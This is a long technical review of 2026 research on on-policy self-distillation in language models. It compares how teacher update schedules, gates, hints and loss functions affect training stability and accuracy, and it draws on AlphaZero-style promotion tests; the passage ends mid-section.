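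Early in training, the useful part of the gradient is much larger than these pushes. As the student approaches the teacher's average, only the useful part shrinks. Yang and colleagues argue that the pushes then accumulate in the weights as clues for guessing the solution from the problem. This would explain both the early peak in accuracy and the growing number of references to a solution the student can't see.

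The theorem does not prove that last step, since pushes that cancel on average need not build up in any particular direction. It also treats the solution as random for each problem. If every training problem has just one solution, a large enough student could close the gap on those problems by memorising each problem's solution. That student would leak more, even though its loss was lower. The formula for the size of the pushes also omits interactions between tokens, which can make the true size larger or smaller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the omission in their appendix.

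Their experiments fit the account. The gap between student and teacher fell briefly and then stayed near its initial level. With a separate teacher that saw only the problem, the gap shrank steadily. References to an unseen solution increased under all three forms of the loss they tested. The increase was largest when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token, and smallest when the loss covered only the student's most likely token.

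Leakage is a separate problem from an unstable training loop. Freezing the teacher's weights should not prevent it, because a frozen teacher that sees the solution still pushes the student in ways that depend on that solution. A teacher that changes during training could make leakage worse. If the shared weights pick up clues about solutions, the teacher may become more sensitive to the solution in its prompt, which would increase the mutual information and the size of the pushes.

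Yang and colleagues describe a training set-up that copies the student into the teacher every ten steps, so both the hint and the changing teacher may contribute to the decline in accuracy. Repeating the run with a frozen teacher would show how much of the decline comes from the hint alone. Their remedy uses a check of the final answer to set the direction of each update, and uses the teacher only to adjust the update's size.

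### Search agents that ignore the question

*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (Yang, Meng and Wen, 2026) applies self-distillation to a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, makes five attempts at each question. In each attempt, it writes its reasoning and search queries, reads the passages the search returns, and gives an answer. If an attempt succeeds, the teacher sees it while scoring the others.

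When the teacher used the student's current weights, the success rate stayed close to zero for much of the run. The model often answered better with a successful attempt in its prompt, so a weak teacher cannot be the whole explanation. Yang, Meng and Wen conclude that the student had fallen back on templates, which they call decoding collapse. Its attempts looked varied but followed a few recurring patterns of reasoning and searching, largely regardless of the question. The teacher's scores on such text contain little information about how to find the answer.

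The evidence for templates is indirect. The researchers infer them from the low success rate and from the falling share of attempts for which the teacher had a usable hint. They do not measure how far the outputs depended on the question. The share of usable hints would have fallen anyway, because a hint requires at least one success in the group:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in five |
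|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

This creates another loop, in which a student that gets worse produces fewer successful attempts, so it receives fewer useful targets and has less chance to recover. Freezing the teacher's weights does not remove the loop, because the hints still come from the student.

The teacher's changing weights were part of the problem, because training recovered from an early decline when the teacher was frozen or updated slowly toward the student. With the slowly updated teacher, the student's average score on seven tests rose from 0.114 to 0.206. Training the same starting model with GRPO raised the score to 0.348.

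The hint also caused problems when the teacher was a separate, larger model. Without a hint, this teacher improved the student steadily from the start, but adding a successful attempt to its prompt made training less effective. Yang, Meng and Wen suggest that the successful attempt makes the teacher behave as if it has already found the evidence, while the student still has to search for it. This resembles the loss of doubt in mathematics, where the teacher also doesn't need to do the work that the student must do.

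### The loop that remains when the teacher is fixed

A separate, frozen teacher that sees only the problem removes both the shared weights and the hint, but the student still writes the texts that the teacher scores. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this remaining loop in mathematics and divides it into two stages.

The first stage, called conversion, turns the teacher's corrections into changes to the student's weights. The size of the update depends on how large the corrections are, how strongly the weights respond to them, and how closely the resulting changes align in direction. Two equally large changes in opposite directions cancel, so the student learns nothing from them, however far its predictions are from the teacher's.

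This helps explain why a strong model can be a poor teacher. A student with 7 billion weights learned well from a model of the same size that had been through reinforcement learning, but little from a model with 14 billion weights. The student's weights responded about equally to both teachers' corrections, but the changes produced by the smaller teacher's corrections agreed about three times as well. The smaller teacher's largest corrections tended to fall at the beginnings of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teacher's fell more often on technical details, such as digits.

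In a smaller pair of runs, the difference developed during training. Hong and colleagues measured how strongly the student responded to the same initial corrections at different times. After 200 steps, its response had doubled in the successful run and fallen by about a sixth in the unsuccessful one.

In the second stage, broadcast, a correction on one text spreads through the shared weights to other texts, including ones the student has not yet written. The loss can therefore change because the student predicts differently on the same texts or because it writes different texts. Hong and colleagues separate these effects by testing earlier and later versions of the student on each other's texts.

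Two students, each with 1.5 billion weights, were trained with the same teacher. One, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had not learned to write long passages of reasoning. Training with this teacher discouraged early answers, so the student wrote longer responses that became incoherent. Its loss rose from 0.58 to 0.85 over the first 20 steps. Closer agreement with the teacher on fixed texts lowered the loss by 0.19, but the change in what the student wrote raised it by 0.46.

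The researchers also followed a fixed set of points at which the student could either answer or continue reasoning. Its average probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.19 after 20 steps and to 0.07 after 100. The teacher's probability stayed at 0.30, so the student overshot a fixed target. Corrections on other texts presumably carried over to these points through the shared weights.

At step 20, answering immediately and continuing to reason were about equally likely to lead to a correct answer. By step 100, only 8 per cent of the student's continuations reached the correct answer, compared with 60 per cent when the teacher continued from the same points. Continuing was therefore reasonable for the teacher but not for the student, which by then could rarely finish the reasoning.

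The student's loss eventually fell, dropping from 0.79 to 0.06 on one batch of training texts as the student learned to copy the teacher's predictions. Copying them did not make the student better at mathematics, because the texts were so incoherent that the teacher's predictions were uncertain. Within 100 steps, the student's accuracy on MATH, a standard set of problems, had fallen substantially.

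The other student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already reason at length. Its loss fell from 0.263 to 0.015, mostly because it agreed more closely with the teacher on given texts, and its accuracy improved. It also learned when to stop and check. Before training, it began sentences with "wait" more often than the teacher in some places and less often in others, and training corrected both. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a teacher with the solution in its prompt mostly taught the student to express less doubt.

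Hong and colleagues prepare a weak student for on-policy distillation by first training it offline on solutions that the teacher wrote. This gives the student practice at continuing the kind of text that on-policy distillation will later lead it to write. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one to four passes through these solutions left accuracy on MATH-500 between 45.7 and 47.1 per cent. But more preparation made on-policy distillation more effective. After 100 steps, accuracy was 45.9 per cent with the least preparation and 56.2 per cent with the most. A student's accuracy beforehand is therefore a poor guide to whether it is ready for on-policy distillation.

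Hong and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with the same amount of further offline training, both after the preparation stage. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the students trained on-policy solved more problems within 32 attempts and solved them more reliably. This held for three student-teacher pairs from the Qwen and Llama families. Each configuration was run only once and tested only on mathematics, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

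## How fast should a language model's self-teacher follow it?

The results of language-model studies from 2026 conflict. In most of them, copying the student into the teacher at every step ruins training, but in one it gives the best result. Keeping the teacher frozen is usually safe, though updating it at some speed usually works better. The studies also differ in what the teacher sees, which loss they use and how the student reasons before training, and these differences probably matter more than any single best speed.

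### When a copy at every step ruins training

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each given an expert's demonstration. A frozen teacher kept training stable but produced a weaker student, because it didn't incorporate what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher let small random changes in token probabilities grow through the feedback loop until training diverged. An EMA teacher was stable and produced the best student. They tried alpha values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, which correspond to average lags of 99, 49 and 19 steps.

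In *Spatial-OPSD*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Their teacher receives depths, distances and camera positions computed by other software, but never the answer. They trained in rounds and measured accuracy on SPAR-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, where the model scored 35.1 per cent before this training.

| Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
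|---|---|---|---|
| Copied at every step | 0.0% | – | – |
| Frozen throughout | 44.8% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Copied after each round | 44.8% | 47.5% | 47.6% |

A score of exactly zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The other two teachers were identical in the first round because neither had changed yet. After that, the student slowly got worse with the frozen teacher. With the refreshed teacher, it improved for one more round and then gained little.

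### Twelve schedules on chemistry questions

Guo and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the teacher's hint was usually a different response from the student that had succeeded. The table gives one run per schedule. Entropy measures how random the student's token choices are. In natural units, an entropy of 0.7 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens, and an entropy of 3 is like choosing between 20.

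| Teacher | Average lag in steps | Accuracy at step 100 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | 0 | Stopped at step 16 | – |
| Every 2 steps | 0.5 | 22.5% | 5.2 |
| Every 3 steps | 1 | 67.3% | 3.7 |
| Every 4 steps | 1.5 | 65.6% | 4.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 2 | 65.3% | 3.5 |
| Every 8 steps | 3.5 | 59.6% | 2.6 |
| Every 10 steps | 4.5 | 66.9% | 0.8 |
| Every 20 steps | 9.5 | 62.9% | 0.7 |
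| Every 50 steps | 24.5 | 75.5% | 0.4 |
| EMA, alpha = 0.1 | 9 | 64.5% | 2.2 |
| EMA, alpha = 0.04 | 24 | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Frozen | Grows throughout | 69.7% | 0.2 |

When the researchers copied the model to its self-teacher at every step, sequences passed 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the run soon had to be stopped. When they copied it every two steps, the average response jumped from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 between steps 87 and 88, then stayed near the limit of 8,192. That run's final accuracy was 22.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because many responses hit the limit before reaching an answer.

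Refreshing the teacher every 50 steps did best, but a 100-step run is too short to test that schedule. Only the refresh at step 50 could affect the student before the test, so the best run differed from the frozen-teacher run by a single refresh.

Longer runs changed the ranking. These are the results on chemistry after 300 steps:

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 74.4% | 0.0% |
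| EMA, alpha = 0.04 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| Frozen from the start | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Snapshot from the 50-step schedule, frozen from step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% |

With the teacher refreshed every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at step 187 and fell to zero by step 189. The student had begun to repeat itself, and it never recovered because later refreshes copied the failed student into the teacher. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the refresh at step 150, when the student's entropy was unusually high, at about 0.98.

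The run with the teacher frozen from step 100 supports part of this explanation, because it skipped that refresh and did not collapse, but it does not show that a refresh would have been safe when training was more stable. The 50-step schedule also failed with all three random seeds on chemistry, between steps 189 and 230, and with all three on biology, between steps 120 and 170. Since all six runs failed, the cause is more likely to be a deviation that grows as the refreshes continue than unlucky timing. The high entropy at step 150 may have been an early sign of this deviation. The schedule did not fail in single runs on physics and tool use, although accuracy on tool use fell from 61.2 to 46.7 per cent.

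The EMA teacher never caused a collapse, but the student's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 over the chemistry run and also ended high on the other three tasks. The accuracy figures probably don't reflect all of this randomness, because testing used a lower sampling temperature than training. The EMA run beat the frozen one by six points at its best step but was slightly behind by the end, so the choice of teacher depends partly on whether the researcher can test often and stop near the best step. Guo and colleagues' own rule, which refreshes the teacher only after certain checks, ended at 80.6 per cent.

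### Lag, or stillness between updates?

Guo and colleagues conclude that stable training depends on isolation, meaning periods when the teacher does not change, rather than on the teacher's average lag. Their main evidence is that refreshing the teacher every 50 steps scored 75.5 per cent, while an EMA with nearly the same average lag scored 71.3 per cent.

The rest of their table does not fit this explanation well. Refreshing every 3 steps scored higher than refreshing every 8 or 20, despite much shorter isolation. Every interval from 3 to 20 steps did worse than the frozen teacher, which has the most isolation possible but still scored below an EMA that had none.

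The table also contains a second pair with almost equal lags, which the paper does not compare. Refreshing the teacher every 20 steps gives an average lag of 9.5 steps, and an EMA with alpha = 0.1 gives 9. In this pair, the EMA gave slightly higher accuracy, 64.5 per cent against 62.9. But in both pairs the refreshed teacher left the student with much lower entropy, so the case for isolation is stronger for entropy than for accuracy.

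Two teachers with the same lag can also move at different speeds. Suppose the hint always puts the target a distance c beyond the teacher, and the student has time to reach it. A teacher refreshed every 50 steps then advances by c every 50 steps, or 0.02c per step. An EMA teacher with alpha = 0.04 moves 4 per cent of the way to the student at each step, or 0.04c. This is twice as fast, so the student's errors may also feed back into the teacher sooner. An EMA with alpha = 0.02 would match the refreshed teacher's speed, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

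Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length before answering, on mathematics problems for 50 steps. One teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way to the student's at every step. Another's stayed fixed for ten steps and then moved 40 per cent of the way at once, which is about the same as ten 5 per cent updates (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). By the same reasoning as before, these teachers move at 0.05c and 0.04c per step.

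| Teacher | Average lag in steps | AIME accuracy | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 32.7% | 67.4% |
| Frozen | Grows throughout | 56.4% | 71.9% |
| EMA, alpha = 0.05 | 19 | 34.4% | 65.3% |
| 40 per cent mixed in every 10 steps | 19 | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| Full copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 57.5% | 72.9% |

This is better evidence for isolation than Guo and colleagues' own comparison. The full copy kept the teacher closest to the student and still did best, so closeness did not ruin the EMA run. But only four refreshes could affect the student in 50 steps, which may be too few to reveal a failure. Guo and colleagues' 50-step schedule reached its best accuracy after three refreshes and then collapsed. The full copy's advantage over a frozen teacher was also only about one point.

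The EMA's result also depended sharply on alpha. Accuracy on AIME was 57.9 per cent with alpha = 0.005, 56.0 with 0.01, 52.7 with 0.02 and 34.4 with 0.05. An alpha of 0.05 may lie just beyond a stability threshold, where a small difference between two schedules could have a large effect. The teacher with alpha = 0.005 hardly moved, since the original model still made up about 78 per cent of its weighted average after 50 steps.

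### The effect of the task and the trained tokens

The best speed varied with the training task. After training on tool use, Wang and colleagues got the highest average over six tests with a frozen teacher, at 68.2 per cent. The fastest EMA came second with 67.2, and the slower EMAs scored between 64.8 and 66.1. After training on science questions, all the averages were between 66.9 and 68.8 per cent. On the science questions, the EMA with alpha = 0.05 scored 72.3 per cent and the frozen teacher 69.5, so a faster teacher can improve performance on the trained task while other abilities decline.

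The results also depend on which tokens the student learns from. In the mathematics runs above, the loss covered only the tokens after the student's long private reasoning. When Wang and colleagues included the reasoning, accuracy on AIME fell to 38.1 per cent with a frozen teacher and to 8.1 per cent with alpha = 0.05. After tool-use training, where the reasoning is short, AIME accuracy was about 53 per cent at every teacher speed they tried. Long reasoning contains many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right, so a fast teacher absorbs and reinforces more irrelevant patterns.

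The same EMA failed completely when training moved from one subject to another. After mathematics and then science, the model averaged 55.3 per cent over ten tests. After a third stage on tool use, it averaged 0.05 per cent and endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics. With a frozen teacher, the average fell from 67.0 per cent after science to 52.6 per cent after a fourth stage on programming. With GRPO, which uses no teacher, the average rose to 69.9 per cent over the same four stages.

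Wang and colleagues describe this collapse as a loop in which the student writes the command, the teacher made from that student supports it, and the next update makes the command more likely. Tool use requires a different answer format, and that change probably started the loop. When programming replaced tool use as the third stage, the model lost its ability to use tools but kept much of its accuracy elsewhere.

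### A case where the fastest teacher won

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, by researchers at Meta and the University of California, Riverside, reached the opposite result. Its method, Dynamic Co-Evolution (DCE), copies the student into the teacher at every step. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, so the model answered directly. The teacher saw worked solutions to the training problems. The student also trained on shorter rewrites of its own responses if a checker accepted the rewrites' answers.

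The test consisted of 120 competition problems with 12 responses to each. Before training, the model scored 19.5 per cent.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 50 | Distance climbed by step 50 in the one-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 41.0% | 41.0% | 0.9 |
| Refreshed every 30 steps | 60.0% | 49.2% | 1.4 |
| Refreshed every 20 steps | 63.3% | 57.6% | 1.7 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 63.5% | 60.8% | 2.0 |
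| EMA, alpha = 0.3 | 65.0% | 60.7% | 2.2 |
| EMA, alpha = 0.5 | 64.5% | 63.3% | 2.3 |
| EMA, alpha = 0.7 | 65.4% | 62.8% | 2.3 |
| Copied every step | 66.0% | 61.3% | 2.5 |

The last column is calculated from the earlier one-number model, with a gain of one and a target that stays one unit beyond the teacher. The student covers 5 per cent of the distance to the target at each step, a value chosen for illustration. The measured accuracies follow nearly the same order as the calculated values, as expected if the hint kept pointing in a useful direction and lag mainly slowed the student down.

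The ranking among the fastest teachers is uncertain. Random variation in the sampled responses gives each score a standard error of up to about 1.3 points, each schedule was run only once, and the best accuracies come from checkpoints chosen using the test problems. The gap between the frozen teacher and the others is far larger. It also appeared without the rewrites, when the teacher copied from the model at every step scored 65.8 per cent and the frozen teacher scored 48.0.

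These EMA teachers followed the model much faster than those in the other studies. A teacher with alpha = 0.3 lags the model by 2.3 steps on average, compared with 19 to 99 steps for the values that Shenfeld and colleagues tried. The experiment therefore shows that a very fast teacher can work, but not that it would beat a slow EMA.

Smaller models were less stable with the same method. Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.9 per cent at step 50 but only 1.5 per cent at step 200, when its responses averaged about 32,000 tokens and had reached the length limit. Guo and colleagues' student also produced longer and longer text when they copied its weights into the teacher at every step. The same failure may therefore have occurred in both studies, but at very different times.

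### What could explain the disagreement

One likely reason is the model's starting point. With thinking mode on, the original Qwen3-8B already scored 62.1 per cent on the same 120 problems, using about 18,100 tokens per response. After DCE training, the non-thinking mode scored 66.0 per cent with about 17,600 tokens. Much of the gain may have come from restoring an ability the model already had in thinking mode. The student could benefit from changing a lot, and a frozen teacher could produce only part of that change.

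Measurements on a fixed set of wrong responses support this. The researchers recorded the probability of the word that started each revision within a response, such as "Wait". Over 200 steps, it rose from 30 to 77 per cent for the student and from 33 to 77 per cent for the teacher. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the hint reduced expressions of doubt, and a moving teacher made the decline worse. A fast teacher may speed up whatever change the hint causes, whether or not it is useful.

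Longer reasoning is not the whole explanation, because DCE without rewrites also raised Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT from 56.2 to 62.0 per cent while its responses grew by only about 3 per cent. But the frozen teacher in that comparison saw the solution in a different part of the prompt, so the gain cannot be credited to the schedule alone.

The prompt had a large effect of its own. DCE puts the solution in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, and then gives the model an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The other two formats in the table put the solution in the user's turn.

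| Position of the solution (Qwen3-8B) | Frozen teacher | Copied every step |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn | 41.0% | 66.0% |
| User's turn, solution after the instruction | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| User's turn, instruction after the solution | 32.4% | 56.2% |

Copying the student's weights into the teacher at every step gave the best results in all three formats, so the placement of the solution does not explain why it beat a frozen teacher on this model. Placement mattered more on Gemma, where copying at every step reached only 55.8 or 54.3 per cent with the solution in the user's turn, slightly below the untrained model.

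The teacher in DCE also sees only the first 512 tokens of the solution. A longer solution may be cut off before the final answer, which leaves the teacher some reason to keep checking. Guo et al. and Wang et al. instead used the student's own successful responses as hints, which gives the student another way to change its target. But outside hints are not enough to make copying at every step safe, since it still failed when Shenfeld et al. and Liu et al. used them.

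The loss may matter as much as the hint. DCE uses the forward KL divergence. The same every-step teacher reached 60.4 per cent with the reverse KL divergence. It reached only 18.0 per cent, less than before training, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

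The loss can have such an effect because a student learns to use words it rarely writes much more readily with the forward KL divergence. If the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.001, the forward KL divergence pushes up the student's logit for that word with a gradient of about 0.3, compared with about 0.006 for the reverse KL divergence and about 0.003 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This could explain why a fast teacher brings little benefit with the other losses. It does not explain why a fast teacher makes training unstable, since the Jensen-Shannon run in the DCE study produced short responses, while Guo and colleagues' run produced ever longer ones.

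The learning rate is a weaker explanation. DCE used 0.000005, half the rate in the chemistry and mathematics studies, and trained small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of all the weights. Smaller steps would delay a runaway, but the student still changed substantially, with its responses becoming about four times as long within 50 steps.

The DCE runs may have ended too early to show a failure, though accuracy on Qwen3-8B was almost flat between steps 100 and 200. The DCE runs used 16 responses per step, or 3,200 in 200 steps, while Guo and colleagues' 300-step runs used 19,200.

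The verified rewrites helped stabilise some runs. Without them, Qwen3-4B fell from 60.0 per cent at step 50 to 49.6 at step 200, but with them it ended at 61.9. Qwen3-8B stayed above 64 per cent from step 50 even without them, so they cannot explain its success with a fast teacher.

### Experiments that would decide it

The claim about isolation needs schedules that differ in how long the teacher stays still and in little else. One way is to extend Wang and colleagues' comparison, increasing both the interval and the share of the student mixed in at each update:

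| Steps between updates | Share of the student mixed in | Average lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 19.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 19.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 20.7 |

The lag stays almost constant, but the teacher's speed falls from 0.05c to about 0.03c per step, so the experiment would also need an EMA with alpha = 0.03. If the 20-step schedule beat both EMAs over several seeds and at least 300 steps, the likely cause would be that the teacher holds still between updates. If the slower EMA did as well as the schedule, the teacher's lower speed would be the simpler explanation.

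To settle the larger disagreement, researchers would need to test the same schedules in both the chemistry and the competition-mathematics set-ups: a copy at every step, EMAs with alpha = 0.02 and 0.3, a refresh every 50 steps, and a frozen teacher. They could then swap one component at a time between the set-ups, starting with the loss, because changing it alone eliminated DCE's gain. If copying at every step still failed on chemistry with the forward KL divergence, they could next give the teacher a fixed outside solution there. Running the mathematics experiment in thinking mode would test whether the fast teacher won mainly because the student had so much ability to recover.

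## What can keep a bad update out of the teacher?

A fixed schedule updates the teacher at set times, even if the student has just got worse. With a gate, the student or one of its responses must pass a test before it can change the teacher or the target. Gates have prevented several collapses, but each gate measures only a few things, and a student can get worse in ways that those measurements miss.

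### The test that AlphaZero dropped

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned by playing against itself. A search used its network to choose each move, and the network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

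*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the successor, AlphaZero, which has no such test and always generates games with its latest weights. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match does not measure the effect of the gate, because the two programs differed in other ways, but it does show that a program can become very strong without one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a later chess training run of a million steps, which updated the game-playing network every 1,000 steps without testing it.

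AlphaZero probably needed no gate because its targets contained reliable information from outside the network. The rules decide who wins, so the result of a game provides evidence when the network has misjudged a position. The chess run also trained on the last million positions, which limited the influence of any one bad network. A language model that scores its own text has no such correction unless it comes from outside the loop, so a gate is likely to matter more there.

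A gate also has to balance two kinds of mistake. KataGo, the Go program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), kept a lighter test, which a new network passes by winning at least 100 of 200 games. If the games are independent, the two tests compare as follows:

| New network's true chance of winning a game | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test | Passes KataGo's test |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Almost never | 9% |
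| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |

AlphaGo Zero's test blocks nearly every worse network, but it also blocks most small improvements. KataGo's test lets the source of training games improve sooner, but the source occasionally gets worse. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) instead continues the match until a 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely above or below one half. If the interval becomes narrower than ten percentage points first, which takes about 400 games between equal players, the old network stays.

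The test can measure something other than the training objective. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) trains a Go network to maximise its score but promotes it only if it wins at least 55 per cent of 400 games. A network that learned to win by more points but less often would fail.

### Refreshing a language model's teacher only after improvement

Guo and colleagues, whose 50-step refresh schedule did best after 100 steps and later collapsed, designed a gate for full copies of the student. The training program refreshes the teacher only if three conditions hold:

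1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above the level recorded at the last refresh. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. Over the same five steps, the longest response is less than 3.2 times the average length.

The program checks these conditions every five steps. If all three hold, it copies the student into the teacher and records the new reward level. Otherwise the teacher stays as it is. Guo and colleagues chose the numbers from their 100-step chemistry runs and did not adjust them for the longer runs or the other tasks.

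In the 300-step chemistry run, this rule refreshed the teacher three times, at steps 45, 85 and 130, and the student's final accuracy was higher than with any of the ungated schedules. Removing one condition at a time gave these results:

| Rule | Refreshes | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| No minimum wait | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| No reward condition | 6 | 78.1% | 0.0% |
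| No length condition | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the student collapsed at step 218, even though the other two conditions still applied. Without the length condition, the program refreshed the teacher at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the average, and the student finished 3.5 points lower. The runs' best accuracies were much closer together than their final ones, so testing only each run's best checkpoint would have hidden most of the difference.

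Each of these ablations is a single run, but Guo and colleagues repeated the complete rule with three random seeds on chemistry and three on biology. None of these six runs collapsed, whereas all six with the 50-step schedule did. The gated runs finished at 80.5 per cent on chemistry (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 48.2 per cent on biology (standard deviation 0.3 points).

### How much of the gain comes from stopping?

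At the third chemistry refresh, the recorded reward was 0.844, so the next refresh needed a reward above 0.894. The student never reached that level. The teacher therefore stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, during which test accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.6 per cent.

Each refresh requires the reward to rise by another 0.05, and the reward cannot exceed 1, so the rule could have allowed at most three more refreshes. A fixed schedule has no such limit and keeps copying the student into the teacher even after the student has failed. Part of the gain therefore comes from choosing when to stop updating the teacher.

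The two frozen teachers from the earlier comparison give a rough idea of how large that part is. Final accuracy was 72.5 per cent with the teacher frozen from the start and 76.5 per cent with the teacher frozen from step 100. Stopping the teacher's updates at step 100, without testing the student, gave about half of the gated rule's eight-point advantage over a teacher that never moved. The other half may come from better-timed refreshes or from a better moment to stop, but one run of each is too few to separate these effects.

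Results on the other tasks were less impressive:

| Task | 50-step schedule, final | EMA, final | Gated, best | Gated, final | Gated refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.0% | 47.1% | 57.3% | 48.5% | 2 |
| Physics | 67.0% | 66.0% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Tool use | 46.7% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 53.6% | 2 |

The gated rule prevented collapse and had the best final accuracy on all three tasks, but on biology and tool use the student still finished 9 and 11 points below its best accuracy. On biology, the rule's lead over the EMA was only 1.4 points on a 50-question test. Guo and colleagues did not try a frozen teacher on these tasks, so it is unclear whether updating the teacher helped there.

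### Waiting until the student has caught up

Another gate updates the teacher only when the student has learned what the current teacher can offer. *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) trains a looped language model with a reward for correct answers and a teacher that extrapolates the change between the model's first and last passes. Recomputing this teacher from the current student every time gives a loop gain above one, so the method builds it from a saved copy. Every five steps, the method averages the distillation loss and replaces the saved copy with the current student if the average is below 0.02. The loss is half the squared difference in log-probability, so at this threshold the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token typically differ by a factor of about 1.2.

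This gate affects how often the teacher is refreshed, but it doesn't test whether the new teacher is better. A student that has learned to match a bad teacher passes as easily as one that has learned to match a good teacher, and every refresh adds another round of extrapolation. The gate would still block a student that had suddenly moved away from its teacher, for example by starting to repeat itself.

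The direction comes from the reward. Zhang proves that training to the optimum before a refresh multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/beta), where beta is the weight on the distillation term. Without extrapolation, each refresh allows the odds to be multiplied by this factor again. With beta = 1, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy would reach 73 per cent before the first refresh, 88 before the second and 95 before the third. With a frozen teacher, it would stay at 73. The experiments used beta = 0.01, for which the theory predicts almost perfect accuracy before any refresh, so the 100 steps of actual training ended far from the optimum.

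The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 64.2 per cent, compared with 62.3 for the reward alone. This supports adding the teacher but provides little evidence about the gate, because Zhang did not compare the gate with a frozen teacher or a fixed schedule. The threshold may not suit other methods. In the 100-step chemistry run with a refresh every 50 steps, Guo and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 0.005 between student and teacher. The two studies compute the gap differently, but a threshold of 0.02 would probably have done little to delay refreshes on that schedule, and training on it later collapsed.

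### Letting only correct answers change the teacher

A gate can also select individual responses. *VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from on-policy self-distillation with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt, and gives the teacher its own trainable weights. The student learns from the teacher at every token, as usual. The teacher learns from the student only when the student's final answer is correct, and only at the 16 tokens where the two models' predictions differ most.

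The idea is that a correct response shows how to solve the problem without the hint, so a large disagreement there may reveal a prediction that makes sense only to a model with the solution. Ding and colleagues limit the number of tokens because a teacher that follows the student everywhere soon has nothing left to teach it. They compared several ways of choosing responses for Qwen3-8B:

| Responses that train the teacher | Share of all responses | Average accuracy |
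|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.8% |
| Wrong answers only | About 40% | 64.5% |
| A random selection | 60% | 65.6% |
| All | 100% | 65.8% |
| Correct answers only | About 60% | 66.9% |

The order is consistent with correct answers being the useful ones, but the differences are small. Each average covers 90 competition problems with 12 responses to each, so random variation in the responses alone could produce a standard error of up to 1.5 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint on each benchmark.

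Measurements of the teacher are more direct evidence that it changed as intended. When it wrote solutions to 100 training problems, the share that openly mentioned the reference solution fell from 63 to 48 per cent. The researchers also collected 100 of the original model's solutions and checked the reasoning by hand. In these solutions, the number of tokens to which the teacher gave a probability of 5 per cent or less fell from about 24 to 19 per solution.

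A correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, so some bad tokens will still pass this gate. Their effect should be limited, because each response changes the teacher at only 16 positions.

### Checking each change against another model

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic result from removing a gate. Its method, SD-OPD, compares the student, a model that has already been trained further after pretraining, with the original pretrained model, called the base. If a token's probability is higher in the student than in the base, relative to the average shift at that point in the text, the update raises it further, and if the relative shift is downwards, the update lowers it further. SD-OPD recomputes the comparison with the fixed base every round, so each change to the student affects the size of the next.

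The gate is a sign test. A separate, frozen teacher scores the same token, and the update goes ahead only if moving towards the teacher would change the token's probability in the same direction. The external teacher therefore controls which changes happen, and the student's own history controls how large they are. In these experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 guided a student with 1.7 billion weights:

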